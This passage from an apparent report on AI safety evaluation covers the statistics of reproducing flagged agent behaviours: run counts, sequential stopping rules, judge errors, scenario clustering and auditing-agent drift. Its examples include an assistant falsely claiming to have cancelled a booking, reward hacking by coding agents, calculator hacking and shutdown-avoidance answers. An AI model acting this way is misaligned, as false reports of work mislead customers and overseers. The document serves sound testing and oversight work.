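The same input can give different outputs, so a security team that reruns a flagged request has to decide how many times to run it and what to conclude from the number of runs that repeat the flagged behaviour.

Software engineers have a related problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail even when the program hasn't changed. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects are flaky, and that engineers usually treat flakiness as a defect to remove. With AI agents, some variation is normal, so the tester has to measure it.

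### Why one input gives many outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input should give the same output.

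An agent's tools also add variation. A web page may have changed since the last run, or a server may take too long to respond. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that to reproduce a failure, testers must control, replay or at least log these random elements, and that current testing software does little to help. The test itself may also be flaky if an AI agent wrote it. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found signs of non-deterministic code in 5.2% of tests written by AI agents and 3.1% of tests written by people.

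Even at temperature zero and without tools, outputs can differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server that runs a language model processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The effect is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

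For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

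This repeatability slows the model. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a similar method. That method also lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so that runs repeat even above temperature zero. Changing the hardware may still change the output, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips also affect it.

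An exact replay is useful for studying one failure closely, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. A hundred runs with the same seed and tool results give no more information than one. Lowering the temperature to make a test more repeatable can also change the behaviour under test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on a set of 500 tasks. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature one and 20.4% at temperature zero. A follow-up test should therefore use the settings that customers get.

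Bjarnason and colleagues also saw small differences between runs grow. In two runs of the same task at temperature zero, an agent wrote identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. This led it to search a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and only the directory search ended in a correct repair. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length.

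### How many runs it takes to see a behaviour

If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of runs, the probability that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula used earlier for the Hugging Face replicas. A 95% chance requires *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that three runs show nothing |
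|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 73% |
| 5% | 59 | 86% |
| 1% | 299 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99.7% |
| 35.2 per 100,000 | about 8,500 | 99.9% |

The last rate, which Williams and colleagues measured for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, is an average over ordinary conversations, so the 8,500 runs would have to come from 8,500 different conversations. The rate could be far higher in a conversation that calls for arithmetic, and a few dozen reruns of one flagged conversation might be enough to reproduce the behaviour.

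The right-hand column shows why a couple of reruns provide very little evidence. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models sometimes gave unsafe answers even when the prompt and settings stayed the same, and warned against relying on three or fewer samples.

An investigator can save runs by starting each one from a prefix that ends just before the flagged action. Because runs diverge so early, many reruns from the beginning never reach the situation in which the agent misbehaved. Suppose 10% of reruns reach it, and the agent then misbehaves 30% of the time. The overall rate is 3%, so a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once takes 99 runs from the beginning but only nine from the prefix. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the idea of multiplying such probabilities to work from 1951. The investigator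 still has to estimate the 10%, because reporting only the 30% would overstate the overall rate tenfold.

### What a count rules out

If a behaviour doesn't appear in 64 runs, its rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. This is the rate *p* at which 64 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)^64 = 0.05. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of runs, gives nearly the same answer (4.7%).

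Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics to show which claims a clean result supports. If a model safely answers all 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench set, its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is probably below 0.57%. The result is good evidence about common failures, since it shifts the odds in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by a factor of about 14. But it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, because a clean result is likely at either of these lower rates.

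When some runs do show the behaviour, an interval gives the range of plausible rates. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If *p̂* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives 5% to 21% for GLM 5.2's 7 out of 64 in the Hugging Face replicas. The simpler textbook interval, *p̂* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), is a poor choice for rare behaviours because after 64 clean runs it would be 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that the behaviour had been proved impossible.

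Small counts also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. If a developer changed the model and the count fell from 7 out of 64 to 2 out of 64, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

### A rule for when to stop

Setting the number of runs in advance can waste effort, because the answer is sometimes clear after ten runs. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for quality control that checks the evidence after every run and stops when the evidence is strong enough.

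To use Wald's test, an investigator must first choose two rates, one that would justify confirming the flag and one that would justify dismissing it. Suppose these are 5% and 0.1% of runs, and the investigator accepts a 5% risk of error each way. The investigator then keeps a running ratio, starting at 1, that compares how well the two rates explain the results so far.

- A run that shows the behaviour (a hit) multiplies the ratio by 50, because 5% is 50 times 0.1%.
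- A clean run multiplies it by 0.951, which is 95% divided by 99.9%.
- The investigator confirms the flag if the ratio reaches 19 (95% divided by 5%) and dismisses it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

If the first hit comes on run 20, the ratio is 50 × 0.951^19, or about 19.2, so a first hit within 20 runs confirms the flag. One run later, the ratio would reach only 18.3. Without a hit, it falls below 1/19 after 59 runs, and the investigator dismisses the flag. If the first hit comes between runs 21 and 59, testing continues. A second hit by run 99 then confirms the flag, and reaching run 138 without one dismisses it. (A second hit between those points means further testing under the same rule.)

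This test needs about 25 runs on average if the true rate is 5% and about 61 if it is 0.1%. A plan with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits would need 93. The test wrongly confirms a behaviour whose true rate is 0.1% about 2% of the time, because a single hit usually raises the ratio well above 19.

The same test works when the question is whether the rate is at most 0.1% or at least 5%, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains in the context of automated driving. For rates in between, the verdict can go either way. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would be confirmed about a third of the time, so two investigators could easily disagree about it. A behaviour as rare as calculator hacking was across ordinary traffic would be dismissed about 99% of the time, so dismissal doesn't mean that the behaviour is absent. If the flag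 concerns stolen customer data, the investigator should choose much lower rates, which requires more runs.

Limiting each error to 5% may not be enough when most flags are false. In the earlier example of 99 real and 9,999 false flags, if the real ones concern behaviours that occur in 5% of runs and the false ones behaviours that occur in 0.1%, the test would confirm about 94 real flags and 220 false ones. Lowering the limit on false confirmations to 0.1% would require little extra testing here. Two hits within 21 runs would confirm a flag, and 60 clean runs would dismiss it. At most about ten false flags would then be confirmed.

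Testing all those flags would take roughly 600,000 runs. Bhardwaj's experiments cost about three cents a run, which would make the total $18,000. But Bhardwaj estimates that a complex task costs $5 to $15 a run with a leading model, which would raise the total to between $3 million and $9 million. An operator whose agents do such tasks would have to check the records first and save repeated runs for the flags it can't resolve that way.

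Bhardwaj's software, AgentAssay, uses Wald's test to check whether an agent has got worse after a change. It can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, which is better than forcing a verdict from too few runs. Bhardwaj reports that the test reduced the number of runs by 78%, but that figure comes from Bhardwaj's own experiments with three kinds of task.

A different stopping rule suits an investigator who wants to know the rate itself. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops testing when the estimate is precise enough. In nine trials on existing benchmarks and writing tasks, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the scores very little. When a behaviour is rare, a series of clean runs can make the estimate look precise before the behaviour first appears. The tool therefore treats its uncertainty as five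 times larger when the measured rate is below 1%. None of the nine trials had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately.

### Testing until something turns up

Wald's test includes a point at which the investigator must give up. Without one, an investigator who keeps going until the first hit will eventually confirm almost any flag. If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of runs, that investigator has a 50% chance of a hit by run 693, while Wald's test has a 2% chance of confirming the flag.

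Checking an ordinary significance test after every run causes the same problem, because each check is another chance for a false positive. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes simulations in which testers flipped a fair coin and stopped as soon as the result looked significant. As the flips continued, the share who wrongly concluded that the coin was biased approached 100%. Bayesian methods are less vulnerable, but testers in the same simulations who stopped when a Bayesian measure of evidence looked decisive were still wrong just over 20% of the time.

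Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the number of runs was fixed in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid whenever the tester stops but can require many more runs. By the formula for a simple version in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), an investigator would need about 1,200 clean runs to conclude that a rate is below 5%. The formula allows for much more variation than rare events have, so better versions should need fewer runs.

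The flagged event is not a valid repeat, because it was flagged for showing the behaviour and so was certain to be a hit. Counting it as the first run in Wald's test would raise the ratio to 50, and the test would confirm every flag before anyone had rerun anything. A behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions still happens about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily sessions, and any of those occurrences could produce a flag. If records show that the event was real, the behaviour's rate must be above zero, but only new runs can show whether it is 5% or one in a million.

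The same applies to hits that an auditing agent finds while searching for a scenario that works. Suppose the agent tries 20 scenarios and runs a separate Wald test on each. Even if the true rate is 0.1% in all of them, there is a 36% chance that at least one test will falsely confirm the behaviour. The investigator should retest the successful scenario from the start, excluding the runs that led to its selection.

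### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge always recognises the behaviour and never reports it falsely. Suppose instead that it catches a share *s* of the runs that show the behaviour (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others (its false-alarm rate). If the true rate is *p*, the judge will flag a share *q* of all runs, where

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

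Solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to language models. If a judge with a false-alarm rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90% flags 3% of runs, the true rate is (3% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or about 1.1%. In 1,000 runs, about 20 of the judge's 30 flags would be false alarms.

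The corrected figure depends heavily on *f*, which has to be estimated from transcripts that people have checked. If the judge wrongly flagged 4 of 200 harmless transcripts, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. At 0.8%, the true rate in the example would be 2.5%. At 5%, the formula would give a negative number, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) treats as zero. The checked transcripts should also be as likely to mislead the judge as the flagged ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is hardly usable with a poor judge. If *s* is 30% and *f* is 20%, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the answer by ten points.

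Counting alone can't reliably confirm a behaviour that is rarer than the judge's false alarms, because most of the hits are false and a small error in the estimate of *f* could explain the rest. Calculator hacking, at 35.2 per 100,000, would raise the share of flagged runs only from 2% to 2.03%. Detecting that difference would take about two million runs even if the investigator knew *f* exactly. Someone has to check each hit by reading it or comparing it with records. If the check is as strict as XBOW's planted string, *f* is close to zero and a single hit can be convincing.

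An imperfect judge also undermines the sequential test. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 2%, an almost harmless model has a 34% chance of producing at least one apparent hit within the first 20 runs. The simplest remedy is to have a person check each hit before it counts. This takes little time because a test that stops after one or two hits produces few to check.

Checking the runs a judge flags doesn't reveal the cases it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of failure patterns, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate. If a judge catches 20% of cases, a tester needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of detecting a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, compared with 299 if the judge catches every case.

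### Why many runs of one scenario are not many scenarios

Suppose an investigator runs 20 scenarios 50 times each. The 1,000 runs give a good estimate of how often the flagged behaviour occurs in each of those scenarios. They are much less informative about other scenarios, because runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If a scenario contains a phrase that triggers the behaviour, all 50 of its runs contain that phrase.

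Kaur uses a standard correction for this, much like the earlier one for judges that make the same mistakes. If each scenario has *m* runs and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.3, the 1,000 runs are worth about 64. Running each scenario 500 times would raise that only to 66, whereas 200 scenarios with five runs each would be worth about 455. A single scenario can never be worth more than about three independent runs, however often somebody repeats it. (The 0.3 is invented, and an investigator would have to estimate ρ from the results.)

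An investigator can also allow for clustering by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with reviews of 82 scientific papers. It drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, took all the reviews of each one and recalculated the result. It did this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. Someone testing an agent could resample whole scenarios in the same way to see how much the rate depends on which scenarios were in the set.

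*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, 100 for each of 90 prompts. It then multiplied the failure rate by the expected number of queries to estimate how many failures a service would produce. This estimate works if the service's customers send prompts like those 90. The effective sample size for a claim about other prompts is closer to 90 than to 9,000.

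Runs may not be independent even when their prompts differ. If an auditing agent makes 100 attempts and bases each one on the target's earlier replies, Kaur counts the whole series as a single trial. To repeat the trial, the agent has to start again without anything it learned from the previous series. Kaur also recommends running the procedure on a model known to have the behaviour, to measure how often the procedure detects it. If it does so only half the time, a series that finds nothing is weak evidence that the target lacks the behaviour, even after 100 attempts.

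## Which inputs count as the same case

Someone who has settled how many times to run a test still has to decide what to run. No behaviour has a single rate. It has a rate for each set of inputs, and two sets can give very different figures for the same model. If *p*(*x*) is the chance that input *x* produces the behaviour, and *w*(*x*) is the share of the set that consists of *x*, then

rate = Σ *w*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

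The model determines *p*(*x*), but the person who designs the test chooses *w*(*x*).

The maker of a ticket machine can list every combination of buttons and sample from the list at random, but nobody can list every input to a system that accepts free text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word messages, though most are nonsense. An agent's input also includes the earlier conversation and whatever its tools return, such as a web page that can change at any time. An operator can sample real conversations, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation, but those contain only what customers have asked so far.

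### Four distances from the flagged conversation

Suppose a travel company's assistant tells a customer that it has cancelled her hotel booking, and the log shows that it never tried. She files a flag. Earlier in the conversation the hotel's system had failed to respond, and the investigator suspects that this triggered the false claim. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

The closest test reruns the exact conversation up to the false reply. The result applies only to that conversation. Even this test may not reproduce the original input, because the transcript might not include the notes the assistant had saved about the customer.

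Small rewordings change the phrasing but keep the facts. For example, "Please cancel my room in Lyon" becomes "I'd like to cancel the Lyon hotel". Testing them shows whether the behaviour depends on the exact wording.

The investigator can also change the customer, the city and the product while keeping the suspected trigger, which is a system that doesn't respond. If the false claims continue, the finding covers a class of conversations. If they stop, the real trigger may be something the edits removed.

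The tests furthest from the original case start from a description of the behaviour, such as "claims to have done something it has not done", and an auditing agent invents the scenarios. The agent might have the model act as a pharmacy assistant and check whether it falsely claims to have reordered a prescription. A false claim would show that the model behaves this way in some situations, but it would be weak evidence about the flagged hotel booking, and the absence of one would be even weaker evidence.

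### One flag, three rates

The investigator reruns the exact prefix 200 times and gets 60 false claims. She then tries 400 rewordings once each and gets 16. Finally, she has a judge search 500,000 real conversations, checks its hits against the log, and finds ten.

| Inputs | Rate | Verdict it supports | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | 30% | This conversation often produces the false claim | Keep it as a test for any fix, and use it to look for the cause |
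| Rewordings | 4% | The behaviour survives some changes of wording, but wording matters a great deal | Compare the rewordings that fail with those that don't |
| Real conversations | 2 in 100,000 | The behaviour is rare in ordinary use | Set the urgency by the number of customers and the harm to each |

All three figures are correct. A manager who sees only the 30% might shut the assistant down, and one who sees only the 2 in 100,000 might close the flag. If the company handles 200,000 conversations a day, about four customers a day wrongly believe they have cancelled something. That justifies adding a simple program to block any claim of a cancellation that isn't in the log, but not shutting the assistant down.

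If all the false claims in real use came from conversations as prone to them as this one, about one conversation in 15,000 would be that prone (2 in 100,000 divided by 30%). The flagged conversation is probably more likely to produce the claim than most conversations that could, because the customer flagged it only after the claim had appeared.

The 4% is an average, so every rewording might fail 4% of the time, or one in ten might fail 40% of the time and the others never. Rerunning the 16 rewordings that failed would distinguish these possibilities with little extra testing, since about 4% of the reruns would fail in the first case and about 40% in the second. A rate of 40% would mean that those rewordings share something worth finding.

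### Rewordings that should not change the answer

Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, gives testers a systematic way to vary an input. The tester changes it in a way that should have a known effect on the output, often none. A program that squares numbers should give the same result for 7 and −7, so a difference reveals a bug even to someone who doesn't know what 7 squared is. In symbols, a metamorphic relation is a rule of the form

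*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

If two inputs are related by *R*ᵢ (for example, one paraphrases the other), their outputs should be related by *R*ₒ (they agree). Changing the customer's name should not change whether the travel assistant claims to have cancelled the booking.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 such relations from earlier papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4 and two other models, all now old. The tasks included answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text. In about 561,000 tests, the outputs broke the expected relation 18% of the time on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%.

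The researchers then checked 967 of these failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all the failures may differ. The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that changed the input too much or too little. For instance, an edit meant to add a harmless spelling mistake to a question about Chile turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms occurred because the program that compared the answers treated two phrasings of "unknown" as different.

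Repeating a test does not expose a bad edit, because a question garbled by the edit is still garbled in every run. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests nine more times, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad edits appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults they had confirmed by hand.

Bad edits can also make a behaviour look rarer than it is. If a quarter of the investigator's rewordings no longer included a cancellation request, and none of those produced a false claim, the rate of false claims among the valid rewordings would be 5.3% instead of 4%.

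Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness. In about 27% of the tests, the outputs satisfied the relation even though the model's original answer was wrong. An assistant that falsely claimed a cancellation however the request was worded would pass this kind of test, so an investigator should check each output for the flagged behaviour as well as comparing the outputs.

### Listing what an agent can do with its tools

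Rewording one request won't reveal which other tasks lead to the same failure. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe SafeAudit, which they built to find gaps in existing safety tests. It varies the sequence of tool calls instead of the wording. An assistant with ten tools has only 1,000 possible sequences of three calls, far fewer than the sentences that could lead to them.

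A language model reads the descriptions of the tools and proposes patterns, which are realistic sequences of tool calls of different lengths, each with a marked step where it could go wrong. For example, a user asks an email assistant to forward the quarterly accounts to the head of billing. The assistant searches for that contact, finds an employee and an outside contractor with similar titles, and sends the accounts to whichever comes first. The model then turns each pattern into specific requests, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the assistant. The main experiments used 25 patterns with 20 requests each, giving 500 test cases for each environment, such as email or travel. The model chooses the patterns, so this structured search doesn't cover every possible sequence.

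Chen and colleagues count a failure as new if the rules that prevent known failures don't prevent it. A language model writes a rule for each case in an existing test suite, and the researchers reduce these to between 7 and 20 per environment. They add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, drop each new case once the agent handles it safely, and count the remaining cases as uncovered. The same criterion could help with triage, because flags that a single fix would resolve can be investigated together.

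The SafeAudit paper's headline claim is that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour remains uncovered, but in its main results the uncovered share of test cases ranges from 5.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku on web searches to 78.0% for GPT-4o mini with a set of utility tools. SafeAudit found a larger uncovered share than two simpler ways of generating tests in 31 of 36 comparisons. With GPT-5 as the agent, the uncovered share was between 7% and 13% in five environments.

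These percentages don't estimate how often agents misbehave, since SafeAudit instructs the model to discard patterns that a simple rule would block. A case can also remain because the agent ignored a relevant rule, which is a fault in the agent rather than a gap in the test suite. Conversely, random variation could easily exclude a real gap. An agent that failed a case in 90% of runs, whatever the rules, would have only a 28% chance of failing it in all 12 independent rounds.

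The uncovered share rose as the researchers generated more cases, then levelled off. This plateau may mean the model had stopped generating new kinds of cases. Chen and colleagues don't claim completeness, because the space of unsafe interactions is unlimited.

### Forecasting the worst input

A small test can also help predict what a much larger number of inputs will produce. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure *p*(*x*) for each query (a single prompt to the model) in a sample. Most values are tiny. The researchers track how the highest ones grow with sample size and extend the trend.

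Let *q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, Jones and colleagues find that roughly

−ln *q*(*n*) = *C* *n*^(−*b*)

They estimate *C* and *b* from the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The left side of the equation falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter, when *n* grows tenfold. Two more steps of the same kind take it to 3.9, which means that one query in 100,000 should have at least a 2% chance. (These values are invented.)

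Measuring such small probabilities by repetition would take a very large number of runs, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

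The method also worked fairly well for a behaviour closer to those in this report's cases. Jones and colleagues gave a model many standing instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by about 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points for questions where no sampled instruction had pushed that chance above 50%, and those are the questions for which a developer would most need the forecast.

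The forecast assumes that future queries resemble the sample. Adding a new tool or attracting a different kind of customer would break that assumption. Models wrote all the queries in these experiments, and the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to one day of a service with ten million daily sessions requires a factor of 10,000.

The upper tail also matters for individual flags. A flagged conversation may be one of millions, so a very high rate of the behaviour on exact repeats is unsurprising, even when the rate is close to zero for nearly every other conversation.

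### When the definition drifts

An auditing agent that fails to reproduce a flag will try another scenario, and may end up testing for a different behaviour. Suppose it can't get the travel assistant to invent a cancellation, so it simulates a booking system that replies "request received", and the assistant tells the customer that the room is cancelled. A judge looking for false claims of completed work reports that the flag was reproduced. But the assistant has only misread an ambiguous message, which is much easier to provoke than the flagged behaviour.

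*Audit tools of the trade* provides some evidence that the way testers describe a behaviour can affect the result. The researchers used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, defined here as improper workarounds in impossible tasks. With one pairing of auditing agent and target, the average score rose from 1.7 out of 10 with no extra material to 6.1 when the auditing agent received the target's transcripts from a related benchmark and the benchmark's abstract. The abstract alone produced most of the rise. When the researchers used another team's instructions for testing the same behaviour, the transcripts and abstract no longer raised the scores. In another pairing, giving the auditing agent a real codebase lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

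The target model was the same within each pairing, so these differences came from the test. The abstract may have helped the auditing agent provoke the original behaviour, or may have steered the agent towards an easier version. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and language models did all the judging.

One remedy is to set the definition before testing starts, preferably in a form a program can check. For the travel assistant, a case could count as a hit only if the reply says the booking is cancelled, the log shows no attempt to cancel it, and no tool result suggested that it had been cancelled. ROGUE-AI takes this approach and also screens its scenarios for faults. In a trial on 26 scenarios, its reviews and checks rejected all eight faulty ones, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones.

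Even with strict rules, two builders can turn the same description into different tests. Wang and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. Overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 runs for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old ones. But in five of the 11 cases, the incident recurred in one version and not the other. With only about three runs of each version, chance could explain some of the disagreement. Still, an investigator who builds only one scenario from a description should not put much weight on its result.

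Benign control scenarios can reveal a definition that has become too broad. In one control for the travel assistant, the hotel confirms the cancellation and the assistant truthfully reports it. A judge that flags this reply is flagging any mention of a cancellation. ROGUE-AI's controls serve the same purpose, and their near-zero harm rate shows that its check doesn't report harm in every scenario.

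People can also read a sample of the hits and compare them with the original flag. If a fifth of the hits show some other behaviour, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. Cho and colleagues rejected more than a third of the failures they checked by hand.

Researchers have tried all three remedies, but mostly for other purposes. None of these studies ran the same auditing agent with and without a remedy to measure how much drift the remedy prevents.

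### When the trigger is missing

A test may fail to reproduce a real behaviour because it leaves out the trigger, and more runs of the same test won't fix that. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the flagged behaviour is real, and that if it is, it appears in 30% of runs that include the trigger and in no others. If the investigator is only 50% sure that the test includes the trigger, 20 clean runs lower the probability that the behaviour is real from 50% to 33%, and a thousand more would leave it at 33%. If she were 90% sure, the same 20 runs would lower it to 9%.

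ROGUE-AI's failures show how often this can happen. Of its 108 replications, 51 initially produced no harm with any of the five current models, but 39 of those 51 later did. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of the 39 without any change to the scenario, which suggests that the mistake was real but current models no longer make it. An investigator should therefore test the model version that was flagged. The other 16 produced harm in later rounds of repairs. Three of them needed only more turns, and eight needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as an interface that automatically displays images. The unknown notes in the Hugging Face replicas by Slocum and colleagues may be another such missing detail.

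Wang and colleagues also had an easy way to spot scenarios that might lack something. They instructed a model to act recklessly and checked whether even that model caused the harm. This check raised a warning for 44 of the 51 replications that initially failed, but for only 6 of the 55 that showed harm and had a control. If a reckless model does nothing wrong, the investigator should read the transcripts before dismissing the flag, because the scenario may not give any model a reason or a way to misbehave.

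Twelve replications never produced the reported harm. For seven of them, the reports described the damaging command but little of the session before it, so the builders had to guess the rest. Wang and colleagues point out that failing to reproduce the harm doesn't show that the report is false. An operator that has kept the full transcript can start from the exact prefix and avoid most of the guessing.
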